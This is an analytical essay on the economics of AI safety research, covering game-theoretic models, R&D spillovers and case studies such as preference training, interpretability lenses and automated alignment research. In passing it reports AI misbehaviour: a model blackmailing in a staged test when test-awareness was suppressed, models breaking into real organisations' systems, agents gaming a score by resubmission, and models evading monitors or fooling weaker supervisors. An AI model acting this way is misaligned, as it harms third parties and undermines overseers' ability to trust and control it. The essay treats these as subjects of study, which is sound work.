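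A less precise study could be worth nothing. Narrowing the range from 0–20 to 4–16 leaves the developers funding no research, while narrowing it to 6–14 could lead them to fund 14 units. Work on measuring safety may therefore be lumpy too, with little effect on cooperation until the estimates are precise enough.

To test the effect of better information arriving late, Hurlstone and colleagues told some groups halfway through the game that the range had narrowed from $0–$240 to $84–$156, and told others that it had narrowed to $108–$132. The first announcement made no significant difference. The second significantly increased contributions in the remaining rounds. Groups that heard it had an average 61% chance of avoiding disaster, compared with 42% for groups that got no news, but with only ten groups in each condition, this difference wasn't statistically significant. Only two of the ten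 groups given the narrower range reached the $132 that would have made them safe, though it required just $22 from each person.

Both announcements left the expected threshold at $120. Hurlstone and colleagues say the effect of announcing a different threshold still needs testing, and suggest that it could either create a sense of urgency or make people choke under pressure.

If a study showed that alignment needed 60 units of research, the five developers would be right not to pay for them, because success is worth only 50 to them combined. Barrett describes a similar case for climate, in which avoiding the catastrophe costs more than it is worth and treaties achieve only modest cuts in emissions. The developers might still fund research that is useful without a full solution, but they would have to avoid the disaster some other way, such as by not building the systems the research was meant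 to make safe. Funding all 60 units could still be worthwhile for everyone else, since the figure of 50 leaves out the harm a disaster would do to people outside the five companies.

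## Which alignment and interpretability work is lumpy

The invented example simply assumes whether half a result is useful and what the whole thing costs. Four tests help to place real research in one of the games:

1. Is partial work useful?
2. What is the smallest amount of work that achieves anything?
3. Can one developer afford that amount?
4. Does the work need something that only other developers have?

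One line of research can give different answers at different stages.

### Who does the research

According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The review also estimates how many people work full-time on each type of research, inside and outside the companies.

| Type of research | Full-time staff |
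|---|---|
| Adjusting models' training so that they behave better | Over 500 |
| Safeguards around a model in use, such as filters | Over 100 |
| Working out the computations inside models | 100–200 |
| Splitting a model's activity into readable parts | 50–100 |
| Monitoring the reasoning that models write out | 10–100 |
| Detecting lies and deception | 10–50 |
| Getting safe work out of models that might be hostile | 5–50 |

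These figures are rough because Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information. Still, by far the largest group does the work closest to making a good product, while at most 50 people work on deception detection, the running example in the first section.

A narrower count for 2025 found 620 technical safety researchers in the whole field, including 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Its compiler acknowledged that it might undercount those at the large companies. The counts probably differ mostly in whether they include people who train commercial models to behave well. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

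Developers also write only a minority of the papers. In a 2026 count of safety papers, Google DeepMind staff appeared on 107, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51. When the compilers credited each paper to one main institution, the research training programme MATS had the most, with 48, followed by the Montreal institute Mila with 46. Organisations and funders that specialise in AI safety contributed to 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, but only 150 of the 954 from 2026. Most of the growth has therefore come from researchers with no tie to the developers or the usual donors.

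Safety budgets are harder to find than headcounts. DeepMind's reported spending of £1.3 billion in 2024 covers all its work, not just safety, and Arb Research notes that it excludes major costs such as computing for Google's Gemini models. Staff costs are easier to estimate. For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, 200 people working 2,000 hours a year would cost $60 million, excluding computing.

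A large developer could therefore afford the staff for the research in any row of the table except perhaps the first, which it has commercial reasons to fund anyway. If it doesn't do the research alone, it probably lacks a reason to pay for it or needs something its rivals have.

### Training from human preferences

In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. In their method, a person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If the scores are r_1 and r_2, the method assumes that the person prefers the first clip with probability

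e^(r_1) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2)).

The system then practises whatever earns a high score. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way from about 900 choices, which a person made in less than an hour.

This first demonstration was lumpy, because the comparisons would have trained nothing without a working reward model. But the amount of work required was tiny, and either of the two companies that did it together could probably have done it alone.

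Later improvements were incremental. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. Other developers adopted the method, and the amount of data grew. Chen and colleagues cite over 1.4 million human comparisons for Meta's Llama 2-Chat and roughly 300,000 preference pairs for Tülu 3, a model with a published training recipe.

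Free-riding didn't stop any of this. The companies that paid for the first experiments shared the method with everyone, then spent far more on it because it improved their products. But this is only one case, and it is famous because it succeeded.

Preference training also relies on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* compares a more capable model to a student tested by a less intelligent teacher. The student can learn to give answers that the teacher will mark as correct, even when they are wrong. Research on supervising such models, called scalable oversight, has less obvious commercial value today. This resembles the example in which the developers fund the first 3 units of research and leave the next 16 unfunded.

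### Reading a model's internals

Interpretability researchers have a basic difficulty: a single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It rewrites the model's internal activity x as

x ≈ f_1d_1 + f_2d_2 + … + f_md_m,

where each d is a fixed direction that ideally stands for one concept, and each f is the strength of that concept at the moment. Training pushes most of the f's to zero, so that only a few concepts account for any piece of activity.

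Several groups built up this method in turn:

- **Autumn 2023:** Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, most of them independent researchers, and a team at Anthropic separately showed that it worked on small models.
- **May 2024:** Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.
- **June 2024:** OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4.
- **Summer 2024:** Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of over 400 autoencoders for its open models.
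- **March 2025:** Anthropic published circuit tracing, which follows how some features produce others on the way to an answer. It later released tools for doing this on open models.

Each group published something that worked by itself, and the next group improved it or applied it to a larger model, so no step required a joint project. In the terms of the first section, these are better-shot contributions, where the best result matters most but the others still help.

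In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than much simpler methods at the practical task of spotting harmful requests, and their team made the research a lower priority. Arb Research lists other critical papers from that year, including one showing that two autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. But it also lists 44 papers and posts on the approach from 2025, so many people kept working on it.

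A research director could not tell from these poor results alone whether the approach had reached diminishing returns, so that another year of it would have added little, or was a lumpy project still short of its threshold.

The next major step came partly from elsewhere. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It refines the logit lens, a technique that a pseudonymous blogger published in 2020. A language model processes text in layers, and both lenses translate the activity in a middle layer into a list of words. The logit lens assumes that middle layers use the same code as the last one. The J-lens instead measures how a small change in a middle layer affects the final layer, on average:

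J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

h_ℓ,t is the activity in layer ℓ at word t, and h_final,t′ is the activity in the last layer at the same word or a later one. The average covers many positions in a thousand texts. Multiplying the current activity by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual final step ranks the words that this activity makes the model more likely to produce at some point.

In one test, the researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider" partway through the model's computation, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

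Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a safety use for its lens. In a staged scenario that gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity for blackmail, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. The model never attempted blackmail in the original test, but it sometimes did when the researchers suppressed the patterns linked to being tested. Its original good behaviour was therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

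This method can be useful at a small scale. Nanda (2026) found in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that ten texts of 128 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) seem to be enough. Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind interpretability team, reproduced the central claims on an open model with 27 billion parameters. *JLence* is a reproduction run on a single Apple computer with models as small as 1.5 billion parameters. An attempt on the much older GPT-2 failed, so the method may not work on every model.

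Anthropic didn't need anything from its rivals to find the J-lens, but only Google can apply it to unreleased Gemini models, which Nanda wants to do.

Whether interpretability is lumpy depends on what the developer wants from it. Partial work is clearly useful for suggesting what might be wrong with a model, because a lens that reveals even one hidden motive helps. Nanda expects the J-lens to be good for generating hypotheses, but with many false alarms and no guarantee of catching everything important.

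Partial work is worth much less for showing that nothing is wrong. The patterns that the J-lens reads account for less than a tenth of a model's internal activity. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that routine information, such as the running count of characters in a line, stays outside these patterns unless a task requires it. They also mention earlier work in which a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with its actual method. A harmful habit could also be routine and stay outside the patterns. The complete survey, the first section's example of a lumpy good, is still a long way off, and nobody knows how far.

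### Tests and incident reports

Some safety work needs several developers, no matter how much money any one of them has. A developer can run its own tests on a rival's public model, but it can't switch off the filters around that model or read the rival's records of what went wrong.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their safety tests on the other's models, with some of the models' outer safeguards relaxed. Both published their results in August. Anthropic's team, led by Samuel Bowman, found OpenAI's o3 at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models make up facts. OpenAI's models refused far less often but made more mistakes.

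This work passes the fourth test but isn't lumpy, because one set of results would have been useful without the other. The problem is that the benefit goes mainly to the developer whose model gets tested. Suppose a round of tests costs the tester 1 and is worth 3 to the other developer.

| | B tests A's model | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests B's model** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A doesn't** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

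This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. It becomes an Assurance game if each developer hands over its results only in exchange for the other's. A developer that skips its share then gets 0 instead of 3, and testing is worthwhile for a developer that thinks the other is at least one-third likely to do its share. OpenAI and Anthropic completed a full exchange, but under nearly the easiest conditions for such cooperation, with only two parties and a few months of work.

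Incident reports also add up, with ordinary diminishing returns. If each of five developers has an independent 20% chance of seeing a certain failure in a given year, the second developer's records add 16 percentage points to the chance of revealing it, and the fifth's add about 8.

A single report can be useful. In 2026, Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later acknowledged that its checks before release hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added a test that puts a model in a similar position by giving it a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Any other developer could build the same test from the description.

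But the company that had the incident already knows about it, so it gains almost nothing by publishing and faces embarrassment and perhaps legal trouble. In a pure Prisoner's Dilemma, it would report nothing. Anthropic's disclosure shows that other motives can outweigh these costs, at least when outsiders are also affected and might disclose the incident first.

For some dangers, the input that a developer lacks and can't buy comes from governments rather than rivals. Anthropic says that tests of whether models can help to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons should take place in secure laboratories in coordination with governments.

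### Research by AI systems

If AI systems could do alignment research cheaply, a programme that now needs five developers might need only one. Chen and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence so far on whether they can. They chose ten alignment failures that public tests already measure, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours.

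Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing any scores. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

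The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. A method that made no progress on one test got zero overall, however well it did on the others. Chen and colleagues built this weakest-link rule into the score to stop agents from fixing one version of a failure and ignoring the rest.

The agents improved steadily on all ten failures. Their top methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen, and selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%.

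That comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Researchers at leading developers, with more time and resources, might also have done better. The tests only approximate how a model behaves in real use, and nobody checked whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. A second monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. The version on Anthropic's blog has a more confident title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

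Even so, a university group could afford this work. An agent costs about $4 an hour, so running five for 48 hours costs $960, plus perhaps 75 hours of chip time for training. One human idea that took the full eight hours cost $1,200. Chen and colleagues have published their code, and Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had already released a similar agent in March.

Such savings could turn the developers' Assurance game into Chicken. In the invented project, all five developers had to pay 6 each, or 30 in total. If the whole cost were researchers' time and fell in the ratio of $150 to $4, the project would cost 0.8, and any one developer would gain by doing it alone. In the symmetric Volunteer's Dilemma with five developers, the chance that nobody volunteers is 53% at a cost of 6 but only 4% at 0.8.

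However, if half of the 30 were spent on computing, and computing got no cheaper, the total would fall only to 15.4, which is still more than the 10 that the result is worth to one developer. An hour of an agent's work also isn't equivalent to an hour of a researcher's. Chen and colleagues expect computing to matter more for harder failures, which may appear only when a model works on something for days. If every trial takes a week, an agent can't try 150 fixes in two days.

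The agents also depended on other people's work. In a single run without the literature survey, the best method closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. Someone had to build the tests first, too. If nobody has noticed a failure, there is no test for it, and agents have nothing to improve. Cheap automated research may leave the developers waiting for one another to find and measure failures. Incident reports would help with this.

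One further experiment was possible only inside a developer. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the early version's score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for so little data, but the score covers only the ten failures in the study, while Anthropic's full training must address everything else too.

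### One long insight or many partial safeguards

Some researchers think these cases miss the hard part of alignment. In their view, the field still lacks the right concepts for understanding minds and goals, and finding them will take a few people many years of thought, with each step building on the last. They compare the task to developing general relativity, or to Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry.

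In a toy model from this side of the debate, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split among many people working at once. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to solve the four in parallel. Speeding up its arrival by two years would be fatal, even if doing so also completed all 900 person-years of divisible work.

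The 100 years of serial research are lumpy in an unusual way, because the main deterrent is the wait. At $150 an hour, salaries would total about $30 million, which any large developer could pay, and a consortium of five couldn't finish any sooner. With a discount rate of 10% a year, a result worth 10 to a developer in 25 years is worth only 0.92 to it today, and 4.6 to all five developers together. If the research costs the equivalent of 2 today, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. A more patient developer might find the research worth funding alone, which would make the game Chicken, but each year spent waiting for a rival to start would then delay the result by a year.

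People who hold the incremental view expect progress to come from many partial safeguards, such as better training, monitors, filters and interpretability tools. Anthropic lists well over a dozen research directions of this kind that different groups could pursue separately, and says it lacks the capacity to invest in many of them itself. According to Arb Research, the most optimistic version of this view assumes that AI will improve fairly smoothly, that dangerous abilities are harder to achieve than alignment, and that models won't succeed the first time they try to deceive people.

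The case for partial safeguards depends heavily on whether they fail independently. Three safeguards that each stop 80% of harmful actions would together let through 0.8% if their failures were unrelated. If the same actions got past all three, the combination would let through 20%, the same as a single safeguard. Anthropic warns that a monitor's failures might be concentrated in exactly the cases where a model is acting maliciously, for example because the model is deliberately evading the monitor. Extra safeguards might add almost nothing against a model capable of such evasion until they were good enough to stop it, which would make safety lumpy.

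The evidence so far mostly supports the incremental view. Preference training and the automated fixes both produced useful results from small amounts of work, and the J-lens is a refinement of an older tool. Anthropic also found that the biased reasoning it studied after its 2026 incidents had become less common in its later models, and suspects changes to training are responsible. The best evidence against the incremental view is that Anthropic had many of these partial methods before the incidents and still didn't foresee the problem. The disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, after work by three large developers and many independent researchers, are weaker evidence against it.

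But the record comes from models that people can still mostly check, and from problems a team can finish and publish. Research that needs 25 years wouldn't have produced much yet. Oliver and colleagues described this selection effect for collective action in general, where the projects that exist are mostly the ones that produced results early. The evidence supports the incremental view well for today's failures, but much less for systems that can outwit their supervisors.

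Automated research might narrow the disagreement by making serial work faster as well as cheaper. Anthropic reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers on an open problem closer to the hard part, that of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. But those agents could measure their progress by running experiments, and nobody has a way to score whether a new concept of a mind's goals is the right one.

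### Patterns and likely games

The game listed for each result in the table is a judgement, because it depends on what the result is worth to each developer, which no one has measured. The patterns are based on the cases above, except where marked.

| Type of research | Production pattern | Likely game |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration of preference training | Lumpy, but small enough for one team | Chicken |
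| Improving preference training | Continuous, with commercial value | Privileged game at first, then Prisoner's Dilemma |
| New interpretability tools | Better-shot, in separate steps | Chicken at each step |
| A complete survey of a model's internals | Lumpy, with an unknown threshold (judgement) | Prisoner's Dilemma while the threshold is very uncertain |
| Testing one another's models | Continuous, but needs access from rivals | Prisoner's Dilemma; Assurance if results are exchanged |
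| Incident reports | Continuous, with diminishing returns (judgement) | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Automated fixes for failures with good tests | Continuous and cheap | Chicken, or a privileged game if the fix improves the product |
| Finding and measuring new failures | Continuous, with some lumpy tests (judgement) | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Long serial insight | Lumpy in time more than money (judgement) | Prisoner's Dilemma; Chicken if developers are patient |

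## How findings spread between developers and what that does to investment

Whether one developer can supply safety research alone or several must contribute depends partly on what happens to a finding after one of them has paid for it. Spillovers can encourage investment in safety research, because a developer may want its rivals to use what it has found. They can also discourage it, as people usually assume they do in research generally, because rivals benefit without paying.

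When a rival obtains one developer's method for detecting deception, it gains knowledge it didn't pay for. That knowledge alone doesn't benefit the developer that funded the work unless the rival gives something in return. But the rival's models also become safer, which lowers the risk of a disaster that would harm both companies. The rival may also become a stronger competitor, since a bank that only buys models checked for deception by their developers could now buy from either company.

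The funder's net incentive, N, adds these effects to the benefit of using the finding itself:

N = v + h + β(n − 1)(h − ℓ) − c

- v is what the funder earns by using the finding in its own products while no rival does.
- h is what the lower risk of disaster is worth to the funder each time one developer puts the finding to full use.
- ℓ is the profit the funder loses for each rival that does so.
- β is the share of the finding that reaches each rival, from 0 to 1.
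- n is the number of developers and c is the cost of the research.

The lower risk favours funding, while the stronger competition counts against it. The knowledge that rivals gain has no separate term, because they don't pay the funder for it. The funder gains when more of the finding reaches its rivals if h is larger than ℓ, and gains from secrecy if ℓ is larger.

In the invented example with five developers, the research costs 6. If every developer makes full use of a finding, it is worth 10 to each of them, before subtracting any losses from competition.

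| The finding | v | h | ℓ | Funder's net gain | When research pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only reduces the shared risk | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8β − 4 | β above 0.5 |
| Also improves products, with little loss to rivals | 6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 + 1.2β | Always |
| Also improves products, with heavy loss to rivals | 6 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 − 2β | β below 0.4 |

In the top row, a developer that kept the result secret would spend 6 to get 2, so it funds the research only if it can get rivals to use the result. In the bottom row, it funds the research only if it can keep most of the result to itself.

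But spillovers also make waiting more attractive. If the whole finding spreads in the top row, the funder gets 4 and each of the others gets 10, which is the game of Chicken again.

### Two firms that do research to cut costs

The standard model of spillovers covers only knowledge and competition, not disasters. It comes from *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988), which examines what happens when competitors cooperate on research but still compete for customers, as electronics companies did in several government-backed programmes of the time.

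Two firms sell the same product at a price of a − bQ, where Q is their total output. Firm i does an amount of research x_i, and its cost of making one unit is

A − x_i − βx_j.

Each firm's research lowers its own production cost by the full amount and its rival's by a share β of that amount. Firm i's research, x_i, costs γx_i²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. The firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce.

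Start with production. If each firm chooses its best output given the other's, firm i produces

q_i = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x_i + (2β − 1)x_j] / 3b.

The important term is the one with x_j, firm j's research. A fall in a firm's own cost raises its output twice as much as an equal fall in its rival's cost reduces it. One unit of research by firm j lowers firm i's cost by β and firm j's own cost by 1, so the net effect on firm i's output is proportional to 2β − 1.

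Each firm's profit is bq_i² minus the cost of its research. Solving for the research each firm does gives

x = k(a − A) / [4.5bγ − k(1 + β)].

When the firms decide separately, k is 2 − β, the effect of a firm's research on its own output. When they choose research to maximise their joint profit, they also count the effect on the other firm, 2β − 1, so k becomes (2 − β) + (2β − 1) = 1 + β. Research rises with k, so the firms do more research when they choose it jointly exactly when 2β − 1 is positive, which means β is above one half.

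When the spillover rate is above one half, a firm's research helps its rival on balance, because the benefit of the shared knowledge outweighs the harm from tougher competition. A firm deciding alone ignores this benefit and does too little research to maximize the two firms' combined profit. Below one half, the research harms the rival on balance, and a firm that ignores the harm does too much.

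The next table uses the invented values a − A = 100, b = 1 and γ = 4. The last column also includes what customers gain from lower prices.

| β | Research per firm, separate | Research per firm, joint | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 5.9 | 14.3 |
| 0.25 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 19.4 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 26.1 |
| 0.75 | 7.9 | 11.7 | 35.4 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 14.3 | 50.0 |

Both arrangements lead to less research than would be best for society, and the gap grows as more knowledge spills over. If the firms also set their output together, they would do even more research, 16.7 units each when β is 1. But their total output would fall from 86 to 67, so customers would be better off if the firms cooperated only on research.

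With no spillovers, the firms have the opposite problem. In the example, each earns 1,094 after paying for its 12.5 units of research, but would earn 1,111 if neither did any. Each still gains by doing research whatever the other does, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which research is the selfish choice. In *The R&D investment decision game with product differentiation*, Buccella, Fanti and Gori describe earlier work that found such a dilemma for some combinations of spillovers and research efficiency, and show that it can disappear when the firms' products differ.

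In a correction to their paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) explain what determines β. Generic early research is harder to keep private than specific development work, and standardised products make it easier to use another firm's results. Firms can also raise the β between them, up to 1 if they integrate their laboratories. Two firms with a β of 0.25 would each do 11.1 units of research if they set their budgets separately, 7.6 if they coordinated their budgets, and 14.3 if they also shared all their results.

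### When the research reduces a shared hazard

A lower risk of disaster helps both firms, whereas lower costs help one at the other's expense. Suppose a unit of one firm's research reduces the risk from its own models by an amount worth L to each firm, and the risk from its rival's models by β times as much. The research is then worth (1 + β)L to the firm that pays for it and the same to its rival.

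- A firm deciding alone stops when γx = (1 + β)L.
- Two firms deciding together stop when γx = 2(1 + β)L.

Joint research is now twice as large as separate research at every value of β, so the cut-off at one half disappears. Separate research also rises with spillovers instead of falling. If L is 20 and γ is 4, a firm deciding alone does 5 units of research when no findings spill over and 10 when all of them do.

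Much real safety research probably does both things, since a more reliable model is cheaper to run and less likely to cause a disaster. Adding the shared benefit to the two-firm model lowers the cut-off from one half to

β = (2q/3 − L) / (4q/3 + L),

where q is each firm's output when they decide separately. If L is a third of q, joint research is larger once β passes 0.2. If L is more than two thirds of q, joint research is always larger.

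This assumes that the total risk is the sum of the risks from the two firms' models. If the total risk depends instead on whichever firm is less careful, one firm's research reduces it only as far as the other firm can use the results, so secret research does not reduce it.

Patents and secrecy are therefore a poor remedy for this kind of shortage. They help a firm profit from a cheaper production process, but when research is meant to prevent a shared disaster, they deny the funder much of the benefit it paid for. Joint research wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because L includes only the harm to the two firms.

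### Learning from rivals takes research too

So far, we have assumed that a rival receives its share β without doing anything. Cohen and Levinthal (1989) argued in *Innovation and Learning* that firms also do research to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. A firm with no interpretability researchers may struggle even to tell which of its rivals' papers matter. A firm's ability to recognise and use outside knowledge is called its absorptive capacity.

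Their idea fits into a short formula. Firm i's useful knowledge is

z_i = x_i + α_i(θX + T),

where x_i is its own research, X is its rivals' research, θ is the share of that research that leaks out and T is knowledge from outside the industry. Absorptive capacity, α_i, runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the firm's own research. When more knowledge leaks out, the firm therefore has more to gain from increasing α_i.

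For example, suppose an interpretability team costs 3 and its own findings are worth 2 to a developer, so the developer won't hire it. Then a rival publishes a method worth 10 to anyone who can use it fully. The developer would get 2 of that value without a team and 7 with one. The team is now worth 7 to the developer, with 2 coming from its own findings and 5 from better use of the rival's method, so the developer hires it and the spillover raises investment.

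This works only if the method is hard to use. If the rival also releases a simple tool that gives the developer 9.5 without a team, using a team to apply the published method would add only 0.5, so the developer would again not hire one. Easy-to-use tools can spread a safety method widely while reducing other developers' reasons to keep researchers.

Difficult learning also encourages a firm to do more research by making its discoveries harder for rivals to use, so the firm keeps more of the benefit. According to *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Cohen and Levinthal's later account of the theory, learning is harder when a field moves quickly, builds on earlier findings or relies on unwritten knowledge. A firm that stops investing in such a field may never catch up, partly because it no longer recognises the signs that it should return. A developer that closes its alignment team might therefore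 take longer to rebuild the team's expertise than to hire the same number of people.

Cohen and Levinthal tested the theory on 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms, using research spending from 1975 to 1977 and a survey of research managers. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms spent more on research where spillovers were larger, although the result fell just short of statistical significance under one of their methods. Protection from copying raised research spending more in industries that relied on applied science than in those that relied on basic science. The theory predicts this because basic science takes more work to absorb.

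Their results have mixed implications for AI. Computer science behaved more like a basic science than an applied one, perhaps because it advanced so fast, and interpretability is also young and advancing quickly. But they found that protection from copying mattered more in concentrated industries, where a rival's progress harms a firm more, and AI has only a few leading developers, who compete hard. Absorption is also not always difficult, since someone reproduced the J-lens on a single Apple computer.

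*Absorptive Capacity, R&D Spillovers and Public Policy* (Leahy and Neary, 2007) shows that when absorbing others' research is costly, a firm's own research becomes more effective and the effective spillover falls. A published finding may therefore have a spillover coefficient (β) well below 1, even though anyone can read it.

Absorptive capacity also doesn't guarantee that firms do enough research. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, point out that spillovers can increase research and still leave it below the best level for society. In their clean energy example, research in rich countries could make it worthwhile for poorer ones to adopt cleaner technology, but only if they build up the skills to use it. Aghion and Jaravel regard it as an open question whether foreign research gives poorer countries enough reason to do so. A small AI company could have the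 same difficulty with a large company's safety method.

### What spillovers are worth in other industries

Researchers have had trouble measuring spillovers because a rival's research can help a firm by giving it ideas and hurt it by taking its customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two by measuring how close firms are in technology and, independently, how close they are in the market. Technological closeness compares the types of patents that two firms hold:

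closeness = (T_i · T_j) / (|T_i| |T_j|),

where T_i lists the shares of firm i's patents in each technology class. Two firms with the same mix score 1, and two with no class in common score 0. Market closeness applies the same formula to their sales in different industries. To find out what research causes, instead of what merely goes along with it, Bloom and colleagues used changes in US tax incentives that made research cheaper for some firms than for others.

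"Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry" found that the gain from shared knowledge was much larger than the loss from competition. The return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for the research. Small firms produced lower social returns because they tended to work in technological niches, where fewer others could use their findings.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extended the data to 2015 and enlarged the sample from 705 to 1,985 firms. They estimated that an extra dollar of research returns 14% to the firm and 58% to society, a ratio of about four. An earlier version, *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, reports that the ratio had risen from three. Lucking and colleagues also found somewhat stronger evidence than before that firms do more research when others do, as the theory of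 absorptive capacity suggests. The true social return could be higher still, since *R&D and absorptive capacity* (2003) argues that many studies underestimate it by ignoring how research helps firms learn.

The ratio of four is only coincidentally close to the ratio of five in the example of continuous research, where a unit was worth 0.4 to the developer that paid for it and 2.0 to all five developers together. There are good reasons not to apply the measured figure to AI safety. It comes from averages for listed US firms with patents, while much safety research appears in papers and code. The leading AI developers also use similar technology and want the same customers, so both the knowledge effect and the competition effect should be unusually strong. And the measured returns don't include avoided disasters, which could easily be the largest benefit of safety research.

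The studies make it hard to argue that firms usually capture most of the value of their research, but they don't show whether a particular safety finding causes the firm that funded it to lose customers.

### Is exploratory safety research in short supply?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* applies this reasoning to the leading AI developers. It argues that ideas and algorithms spill over more than physical assets do, that exploratory research requires a company to spend heavily before it knows whether the work will succeed, and that competition makes this spending harder to recover. It therefore suggests that developers may do too little research, and it names insurers as one possible source of funding.

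Fixed costs can discourage investment even when findings don't spread. Suppose a method costs 6 to develop and would save the whole industry 12 in lawsuits. A single company that served every customer would gain 6 by developing it. If five companies shared the market equally, each would save only 2.4, so none would pay to develop the method, even if it could keep the findings secret.

The paper treats improvements to preference training as incremental and puts more weight on research that would change how people build AI, such as designing systems to be safe from the start. It also overstates how new the relevant fields are. It describes research on controlling untrustworthy AI systems as less than a year old, but its own references date the first work to July 2024, more than a year before the paper appeared.

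The evidence for an actual shortage is weak. In a survey of machine learning experts that the paper cites, 70% wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, which may mean respondents consider catastrophic risks especially neglected. But the survey measures opinions about how much research there should be, and doesn't connect a shortage to spillovers or fixed costs. The author works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although the company didn't fund the paper.

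Pollution control is a useful comparison because it also protects people other than a firm's customers. The paper reports that one study found more investment in pollution control in industries with fewer competitors, but that later work contradicted it. The effect of competition on this kind of spending is therefore unclear even in older industries with much more data.

AI safety research fits the diagnosis only partly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all paid for early interpretability work and published it, although rivals could use it for free. There could still be a shortage, because they might have done much more if they had received the full benefit. But fixed costs seem unlikely to be the main obstacle to interpretability, since the salaries of 200 researchers would total only about $60 million a year. Fixed costs could matter much more for a new way of building AI, which a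 developer might have to test at the scale of its best models.

The spillover argument is also strongest for findings with commercial value. When a finding mainly reduces the shared risk, part of the funder's return comes from other developers using it. Such research is underfunded because developers wait for someone else to pay and because some of the harm falls on people outside the companies. A policy that only helped developers keep their findings private could make this underfunding worse.

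### What developers share and what they keep

The research described so far includes examples of three ways in which developers handle their findings.

| Treatment | Examples | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
| Published in papers and reports | Anthropic's J-lens; Google DeepMind's poor results with sparse autoencoders; the tests OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models | Learn the idea or result, but often build their own version |
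| Released as tools or code | Anthropic's circuit-tracing tools and the code for its automated safety research | Start using the method at much lower cost |
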